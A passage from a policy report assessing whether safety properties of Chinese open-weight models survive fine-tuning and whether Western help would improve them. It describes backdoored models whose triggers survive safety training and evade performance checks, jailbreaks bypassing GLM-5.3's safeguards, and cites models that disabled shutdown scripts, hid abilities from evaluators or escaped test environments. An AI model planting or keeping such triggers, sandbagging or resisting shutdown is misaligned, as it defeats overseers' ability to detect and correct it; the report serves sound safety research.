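Subliminal learning is also fragile in open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. The effect depended on the system prompt too. One student model, trained with Qwen's standard system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, named wolves 50% of the time with that prompt and 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to the untrained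 model's 9%. A firm would probably lose most of the effect if it replaced the standard prompt with its own after training, but not if it kept the same prompt throughout.

Subliminal learning is therefore a practical risk only for firms that use one version of a model to write training data for another version of the same model. Distilling Claude into Kimi doesn't carry this risk, though Kimi will still learn whatever Claude's answers openly contain. When a firm does train one version on another's output, checking the data for the teacher's trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students became more likely to show both the teacher's traits and related ones.

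### Triggers that stay hidden

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. The hidden behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this result as a reason to look for such backdoors directly, since a firm can't count on safety training to remove them.

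Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a trigger that made a model reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a firm that checked only its performance would not have noticed the backdoor. Backdoors may persist because the fine-tuning data almost never contain the trigger, so few training updates push the model to respond to it differently.

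Backdoor detection has improved. Backdoored models tend to reproduce pieces of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger, and Microsoft's scanner searches those pieces for phrases that produce unusual internal patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft warns that the scanner struggles when a trigger produces varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code.

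Other methods produce clues that a person must interpret. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found phrases close to the trigger in a Llama-based copy of Anthropic's experiment, but none of them set off the behaviour. Backdoors can sometimes be removed too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a specialised form of training that weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

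Researchers planted the backdoors in these studies, so the results don't show whether Alibaba or DeepSeek has planted any. If either company has, Western help with alignment wouldn't fix it, because the backdoor would be deliberate. Help could matter for similar behaviour that is accidental, such as DeepSeek-R1 writing less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A Western firm that fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations is unlikely to remove a fault like that, so only someone who knows to look for it would fix it.

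### Chinese political answers in Japanese models

The best evidence on whether a trait specific to Chinese models carries over into foreign products comes from Japan. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) identified 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. Ito and Takaguchi asked four derivatives of Qwen, 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama 300 politically sensitive questions each, taken from a Chinese safety test. They counted the answers that contained phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

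The Chinese models refused or hedged 40.7% of the time, the Japanese derivatives 11.7% and the Llama models 5.8%. The nine original Qwen models averaged about 54%. If Llama's rate is the baseline, the derivatives kept about an eighth of Qwen's extra avoidance on average, but they varied widely. Two never refused or hedged, one did so 11% of the time, and one did so 35.7% of the time, keeping roughly 60% of the extra avoidance. One derivative responded that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China".

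The developers of all four derivatives had continued pre-training Qwen on Japanese text, a much bigger change than training an adapter, and Ito and Takaguchi couldn't tell why this removed the political answers in only two of them. A lightly modified Qwen would presumably keep more of those answers. The researchers asked their questions in Chinese, though, and a Japanese customer might get different answers in Japanese. Because they counted phrases, they also classed every refusal as political, although some of the questions asked for help spreading disinformation, which a Western model might refuse too. Llama 2 13B refused or hedged 21.3% of the time. The researchers did not name the derivatives, so readers can't compare each one with the exact model it came from.

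Some of the 19 models are officially designated "domestic base models" in a government-backed Japanese programme. A buyer who wanted to avoid Chinese political answers could easily pick one because of that designation.

In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and Perplexity trained the model on about 40,000 related prompts in several languages. In Perplexity's own tests, on more than 1,000 examples, the model answered the sensitive questions, and its reasoning was about as good as the original's.

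In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used an automated search for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. They found no censorship in the 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's R1 1776 at full precision, but refusals in line with Communist Party positions came back when they quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Perplexity's training had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it, much as harmless fine-tuning suppresses refusals without erasing the ability to recognise harmful requests. Firms often quantize models to save memory, so they should test the quantized copy that they run.

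R1 1776 shows that a Western company can remove an unwanted trait from a model if it knows what the trait is and can afford the work. Political avoidance is easy to target because a company can list the forbidden subjects. It would be much harder to list the situations in which a model might fake test results during a long coding task.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The original developer can also leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing used in training.

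The researchers then tried to put the missing knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Guo and colleagues broke refusals with far less text, 100 harmless examples that might come to 50,000 tokens, though the two experiments measure different things. Fine-tuning on customer-service conversations should not restore the missing knowledge, because the conversations don't contain it.

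A major weakness of filtering, however, is that a filtered model could still use dangerous text that a user put in a prompt or that a connected search tool found. The experiment also used small models, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which any useful model has to learn.

Filtering pre-training data may also help refusals survive fine-tuning. Meta filtered unsafe content out of Llama's pre-training data, and Llama was the most stable of the four model families across the fine-tuning methods that Taraghi and colleagues tried. But Meta also gave Llama two rounds of safety training, so filtering may not be the reason.

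### Good faith and deliberate removal

As CAISI warns, anyone who runs a downloaded model can get around its safeguards with few resources. A firm acting in good faith has no reason to do this, and mostly needs to avoid weakening the safeguards by accident. The evidence favours using adapters instead of full retraining, saving copies during training, and testing the final version in the setting where it will be used, including its system prompt and any quantization. If refusals have weakened, training on a few safety examples will probably restore most of them. The firm should be more careful with a derivative published by a stranger, who may have removed the safeguards on purpose and not said so on the label.

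For this kind of firm, much of what Alibaba puts into Qwen probably survives. This supports the case for helping, which in the invented example held even if only a quarter of a property survived. But the best evidence is about refusals, and the case depends much more on whether resistance to hijacking and honest work by coding agents survive.

| Property | Who can install it | Survives ordinary fine-tuning? | Survives deliberate removal? | Strength of the evidence |
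|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Original developer, and deployers can restore it | Often, especially with adapters, but it can collapse | No | Strong that it is fragile, mixed on how often firms lose it |
| Not deceiving or sabotaging | Mainly the original developer | Probably, unless the training data teach bad conduct. Very large models are most at risk | Probably not | Moderate, and mostly from experiments with deliberately bad data |
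| Resisting agent hijacking | Original developer or deployer | Unknown | Probably not, but deployers have no reason to remove it | Very weak |
| Hidden triggers | Anyone who trains the model before the deployer gets it | Often, at least in part | Often survives standard safety training, less often specialised methods | Moderate, from backdoors that researchers planted |
| Chinese political answers | Original developer | Sometimes, with large differences between derivatives | Mostly not, though quantizing brought some back in R1 1776 | Weak, from a handful of models |
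| Lack of dangerous knowledge | Only the original developer | Almost certainly | Largely, against 300 million tokens of retraining, but not if a user supplies the knowledge | Good for small models, untested on the largest |

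## Whether Chinese developers need the help and would use it

If much of Alibaba's alignment training survives in Airbnb's customised Qwen, Airbnb benefits whenever Alibaba improves that training. Whether Western help would lead Alibaba to improve it depends on why Chinese developers don't already make their models safer. Three explanations are plausible, and each has a different remedy.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What could change it |
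|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge: engineers don't know how to fix a flaw | The flaw remains although the developer tries to fix it | Methods, code and tests from people who know more |
| Missing incentive: a fix costs time and computing power, and no buyer or regulator insists on it | The developer fixes the flaw soon after it becomes embarrassing or illegal | Demand from buyers, new rules, public test results |
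| Different target: the developer trains for another kind of safety | The model is strict about some subjects and lax about others | A change in what Chinese rules reward |

Sharing methods can directly help a developer only if it lacks knowledge that someone else has. No American lab can teach Z.ai how to reliably stop people from removing a downloaded model's refusals, because nobody knows how.

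The earlier invented example gave a one-in-ten chance that a developer would adopt the help. That chance has two parts:

$$a = k \times u$$

Here $k$ is the chance that the developer lacks a method other people already have, and $u$ is the chance that it uses the method once it has it. A 10% chance of adoption could mean $k$ is 20% and $u$ is 50%. If $k$ is only 5% and $u$ is still 50%, the chance of adoption falls to 2.5%, and the expected benefit to Western deployers falls from $1 million a year to $250,000, half the programme's cost.

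### Rules that put political content first

China regulates what models say more closely than what they do. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes 2023 rules requiring any model offered to the Chinese public to reflect "core socialist values". A technical standard, TC260-003, sets out how to comply. Developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and drop the source if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information. They must also suspend users who keep trying to get forbidden answers.

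The sampling rule works well for common material. If 5% of a source is forbidden, the sample will usually give a figure within 0.7 percentage points of that. It works badly for rare material. Suppose one document in 100,000 explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The chance that the sample contains even one of them is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{4000}\approx 0.04,$$

and a source fails only if the sample contains more than 200 forbidden items. Filtering out dangerous biology, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*, means judging documents one by one.

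Some test results suggest that Chinese developers know how to train refusals and have aimed them mostly at politics. The original Qwen models avoided about half of Ito and Takaguchi's political questions, while a jailbroken DeepSeek model answered nearly all of CAISI's malicious requests. These results aren't directly comparable, because the tests covered different models and only one used jailbreaks.

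The explanation is weaker than it was two years ago, because official documents now cover much more than politics. TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in that version about abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The third version came out on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator.

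TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no one can repair every copy at once. It lists attacks that insert malicious instructions into a model's input or hijack an agent's goals, the risks that matter most to a firm like Airbnb. It also describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score.

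A Chinese engineer who reads the framework therefore doesn't need an American to point out these problems. But the framework is guidance, and developers can ignore much of it. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, summarises the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan as saying in an interview that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

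### Promises and official tests

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares them with the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made in Seoul that May. Both include commitments to red-team for severe threats and to be open about what models can and can't do. The Chinese version adds a line on safety measures for open-source projects but omits the central Seoul commitment to define red lines and say what the company would do if it reached them. Z.ai was the only Chinese developer to sign in Seoul.

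The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. Singer notes that the alliance's earlier work foreshadowed binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so these commitments may also become law.

CAICT also tests models. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated 15 in July 2025: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It classed one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The tests appear to cover how safely the models write and handle code, which matters to Western firms that use them as coding agents. But CAICT withheld the names of most of the models behind its reported findings, so buyers can't use the results to avoid the worst ones, and their developers face little pressure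 from customers.

CAICT and Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, also found in a joint test that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories of content. One Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which CAICT didn't name, produced harmful content at a 200% higher rate under attack. Researchers at Peking University found that a short, harmless question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without ever stopping, which would matter to a firm that pays for its own computing.

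*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for frontier risks that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also published with several partners. With this and the work of Concordia AI, Fangcun AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Chinese institutions already have a good many test procedures, so sharing more, the help that Knight and Singer favour, is less valuable. CAISI's automated search for new hijacking attacks may still be ahead of what they have.

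### What the four main developers publish

Z.ai has gone furthest. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on 28 August, later than promised. According to Z.ai's model card, hacking ability grew faster than expected, and the score on one test of exploit-writing rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds.

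The delay didn't produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, and Claude's added filters may account for part of the difference. The protections Z.ai had described were screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse, but only the training comes with the downloaded weights. CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, so its public results on Chinese models extend past the July test of Kimi K3.

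In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to releasing open models. It tells developers to attack their own models before release, including by fine-tuning them for harm, and to judge each model by the most harmful version a capable outsider could make of it. The guide says the threshold for treating a capability as dangerous should therefore be lower for an open model than for a closed one. Models would fall into three zones, for full release, restricted or staged release, and no release. The guide leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that the risk is greater with open release than with closed release.

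The guide is strong evidence that Z.ai, at least, does not lack the relevant knowledge. Its bibliography includes *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic's work on filtering training data, OpenAI's study of worst-case misuse of open models and the British institute's advice on managing them. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences, and accept that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies after release. Z.ai's staff helped to write the guide less than three months after releasing a model whose safeguards could be bypassed with simple tricks. They may have learned from that release, or they may have already known what was needed but lacked the time and computing power to do it.

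DeepSeek's record on safety has improved quickly. The model card that DeepSeek (2026) published with V4 in April has eight pages on architecture, licences and data sources but no safety test results, although the company had promised 16 months earlier to be open about its models' limitations. By August, DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to assess an updated V4 Pro, and on 3 December it published its policy on testing models before release. No one has reported that a Western assistance programme contributed to these changes.

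Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes the delay to work with hosting companies on technical details, so it isn't evidence of caution. UK AISI and CAISI used the delay to test K3's hacking ability before the weights were due. The launch post says a technical report will give further details of evaluations, which could mean safety tests or only performance scores.

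Alibaba's models matter most to Western firms, but most of the evidence about the company concerns how little it tells outsiders. Chae and colleagues found that its model cards contain little about safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which grades nine companies. But xAI and Mistral didn't answer either. Alibaba staff contributed to the Singapore research agenda, so at least some of its engineers follow AI safety research.

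### Knowledge or incentive

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) gives one reason to doubt that missing knowledge is the main explanation. It gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Engineers at xAI can read everything Anthropic publishes, and the company can hire former Anthropic employees. If xAI still fails, access to methods isn't enough. However, the grades rest largely on public policies and disclosures, so they measure openness about safety as much as the safety of the models.

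GLM-5.2 also suggests that Chinese developers lack incentive more than know-how. It resists hijacking much better than earlier Chinese models, and no one has reported a foreign programme that helped Z.ai achieve this. Many alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, are public, and Z.ai's engineers can evidently use them. Biology refusals are an even clearer sign of missing incentive. They returned in several Chinese models after public benchmarks showed that they had dropped. The developers knew how to train those refusals, and did so when the lack of them became embarrassing.

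People who have talked to Chinese researchers describe a similar attitude. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Kimi and Xi*, Lily Ottinger, who had visited several labs, said that researchers there expect to make models "exactly as safe as is required by law" because they are short of computing power. Her co-host Aqib Zakaria added that every week of delay costs a lab money, and doubted that regulators check models for hacking or biological abilities before release. Irene Zhang, another host, thought that the Cyberspace Administration probably keeps in close contact with the labs and knows more than the written rules suggest. These are outsiders' impressions, but the shortage of computing power is real. American chip controls probably make it worse, so Washington may be making it harder for Chinese labs to do the safety work it wants from them.

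Methods that take less time would therefore help even a lab that already knows what to do. A lab in a hurry will skip a test for hijacking that takes a month of engineers' time, but it might run one that finishes overnight. For the same reason, finished tools would help more than papers, especially tools that already work with Qwen and GLM.

Chinese developers are most likely to lack knowledge about new problems, such as hijacking. In CAISI's tests, closed American models resisted tailored hijacking attacks better than GLM-5.2, and their developers may have unpublished training methods. But people have hijacked those models too, so even the best methods only partly prevent it.

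### Learning alignment from American models

Chinese developers may already be getting some help without permission. If Moonshot has trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic and the US government say, Kimi might have picked up some of Claude's good behaviour too. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues instead that distillation can erode safety alignment and leave a capable model with weaker limits. It cites research suggesting this in general terms but gives no measurements.

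The standard objective for distillation shows what to expect:

$$L = \sum_x D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

The developer of the student model adjusts it to make $L$ small. $D(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ appears in the training data, $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible answer, and KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. A company that copies Claude through an online service sees only the answers, not the probabilities, but training on many answers has roughly the same effect. If a kind of prompt never appears in the training data, $D(x)$ is zero and training does not push the student to match the teacher on those prompts.

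According to Anthropic, DeepSeek collected answers on reasoning and evaluation tasks, and Moonshot collected answers on agentic reasoning and tool use. Such data would contain few requests for malware and few emails with hidden instructions, so a model trained on it would learn little about refusing harmful requests or resisting hijacking. The training might also weaken the model's existing refusals, as fine-tuning on harmless data can. A developer can repair this by doing its safety training last.

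Honesty on ordinary tasks is more likely to transfer. The coding data includes answers in which Claude reports that it couldn't get a program to pass its tests. However, a developer who wants a better coder will probably keep only the successful attempts, which would remove many of these answers. DeepSeek reportedly also used Claude to grade answers from DeepSeek's own model during training. That could pass on Claude's judgement of what makes a good answer, if the grading covered more than correctness.

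The available results suggest that distillation has not transferred much alignment to Chinese models. In the evaluation that Jack Clark described, Kimi K2.5 was substantially more misaligned than Claude Opus 4.5. That is weak evidence, because outsiders don't know how much of Claude's output was used to train K2.5, or how K2.5 would have behaved without it. Researchers could test this properly by training two copies of one base model, one on an American model's coding answers and the other on equally good answers from elsewhere. They could then compare how often each copy fakes results or obeys hidden instructions.

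A developer that wanted Claude's alignment could get some of it cheaply by adding a few thousand hijacking attempts to the prompts it sends Claude. So the obstacle here, too, seems to be mostly a lack of incentive.

### Official and unofficial channels

The two governments have talked about AI several times without discussing how to train a model well. Their first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement and no second round. By January 2025, Singer could cite only one agreement between them, that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

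Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

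An incident channel could help Western deployers if it carried warnings about flaws in widely used models as well as about escaped agents and cyberattacks, but nothing public so far suggests that it does. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 is better evidence of willingness. He endorsed open source and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, though ChinaTalk's hosts cautioned that such speeches set a theme rather than instruct regulators.

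Unofficial exchanges deal more directly with the models. FAR.AI, an American safety research group, and Concordia AI held a workshop on open-weight governance at the Shanghai conference, and Tse and colleagues thank its participants. They also thank Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* and the main survey of open problems in this field, for comments on the guide. So a leading Western specialist on open-weight safety has already advised on a document that Z.ai helped write.

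Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) holds talks that are more diplomatic. It met the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss-based mediation group, in Munich in February 2026. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao et al., 2026), a collection of papers from the meetings, deals with terrorists and criminals who might misuse AI. Both sides share that worry, but it has little to do with Western firms' use of Chinese models.

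In August, the same centre discussed Kimi K3 and safety on its podcast with a Tsinghua governance scholar and Li Xiaojian, the founder of Fangcun Leap, apparently the group that tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) lists topics including the lessons of 60 published system cards, the value of third-party testing, a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks" and the safety of agents while they run. Western deployers would share most of these concerns. The speakers were all Chinese, so the podcast shows a domestic debate but is not itself a channel for help.

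### Foreign money and foreign papers

Direct help could backfire. If an American foundation or government agency paid for alignment work in Beijing, Chinese officials might see it as an attempt to slow or steer a strategic industry. They could then shut the programme down and treat AI safety as a foreign cause, which would hurt the Chinese researchers who already work on it. Beijing has some reason to be suspicious, since Washington restricts China's access to chips and talks openly about staying ahead. TC260 lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks to AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

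Singer's account of the 2024 commitments supports this worry. He argues that ideas last longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace them to Chinese roots, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, down to some identical wording. The ideas gained acceptance under a Chinese name and through a Chinese ministry, which would have been harder for an American programme under its own name.

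Publishing a method avoids most of the problem because it requires no partner, no money sent to China and no permission from Beijing. A lab can use a paper without admitting it needs help, and Tse and colleagues cite dozens of foreign papers. Publication also avoids some American obstacles. A Just Security article proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the US export blacklist with an exemption for safety dialogues, but published research wouldn't need the exemption.

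But a lab that doesn't care about a problem can ignore a paper more easily than a colleague, and a paper leaves out much of the know-how needed to make a method work at full scale. Concordia AI may be the best intermediary, since it is based in Beijing, works with Z.ai and DeepSeek, and already brings foreign researchers into the discussion. However, a large foreign grant to it could raise the same suspicion and make it less useful.

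### Signs that the help is working

Meetings and signatures are weak evidence that models get safer, as DeepSeek's V4 model card showed after the company's 2024 promise. The clearest evidence would be a Chinese release that cites a shared method and does better on a test the developer couldn't train against, such as CAISI's private hijacking benchmark.

Even then, the model might have improved without the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moonshot cites a published defence against hijacking in describing a new version of Kimi, and the success rate of attacks falls from 30% to 12%. If the rate for Chinese models that didn't use the method fell from 30% to 24% over the same period, only 12 of Kimi's 18 points could be due to the method. The comparison would still overstate the method's effect if Moonshot had worked harder on safety than its rivals, so it would help to check whether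 Kimi had also improved on flaws that the method doesn't address.

The next GLM release offers an early chance to see whether a Chinese developer will use published safety methods. Z.ai's guide recommends filtering hazardous text out of training data, so Z.ai should say in the next model card whether it did this and for which subjects. Researchers can't inspect the data, but they can fine-tune the weights on biology and measure how much text it takes to restore the missing knowledge. If it takes as much as it did in *Deep Ignorance*, Z.ai has probably used a free Western method. If Z.ai doesn't report filtering and the model has all of GLM-5.3's knowledge, publishing more papers won't help much, and buyers or regulators will have to give Z.ai a reason to use the ones it has already read.
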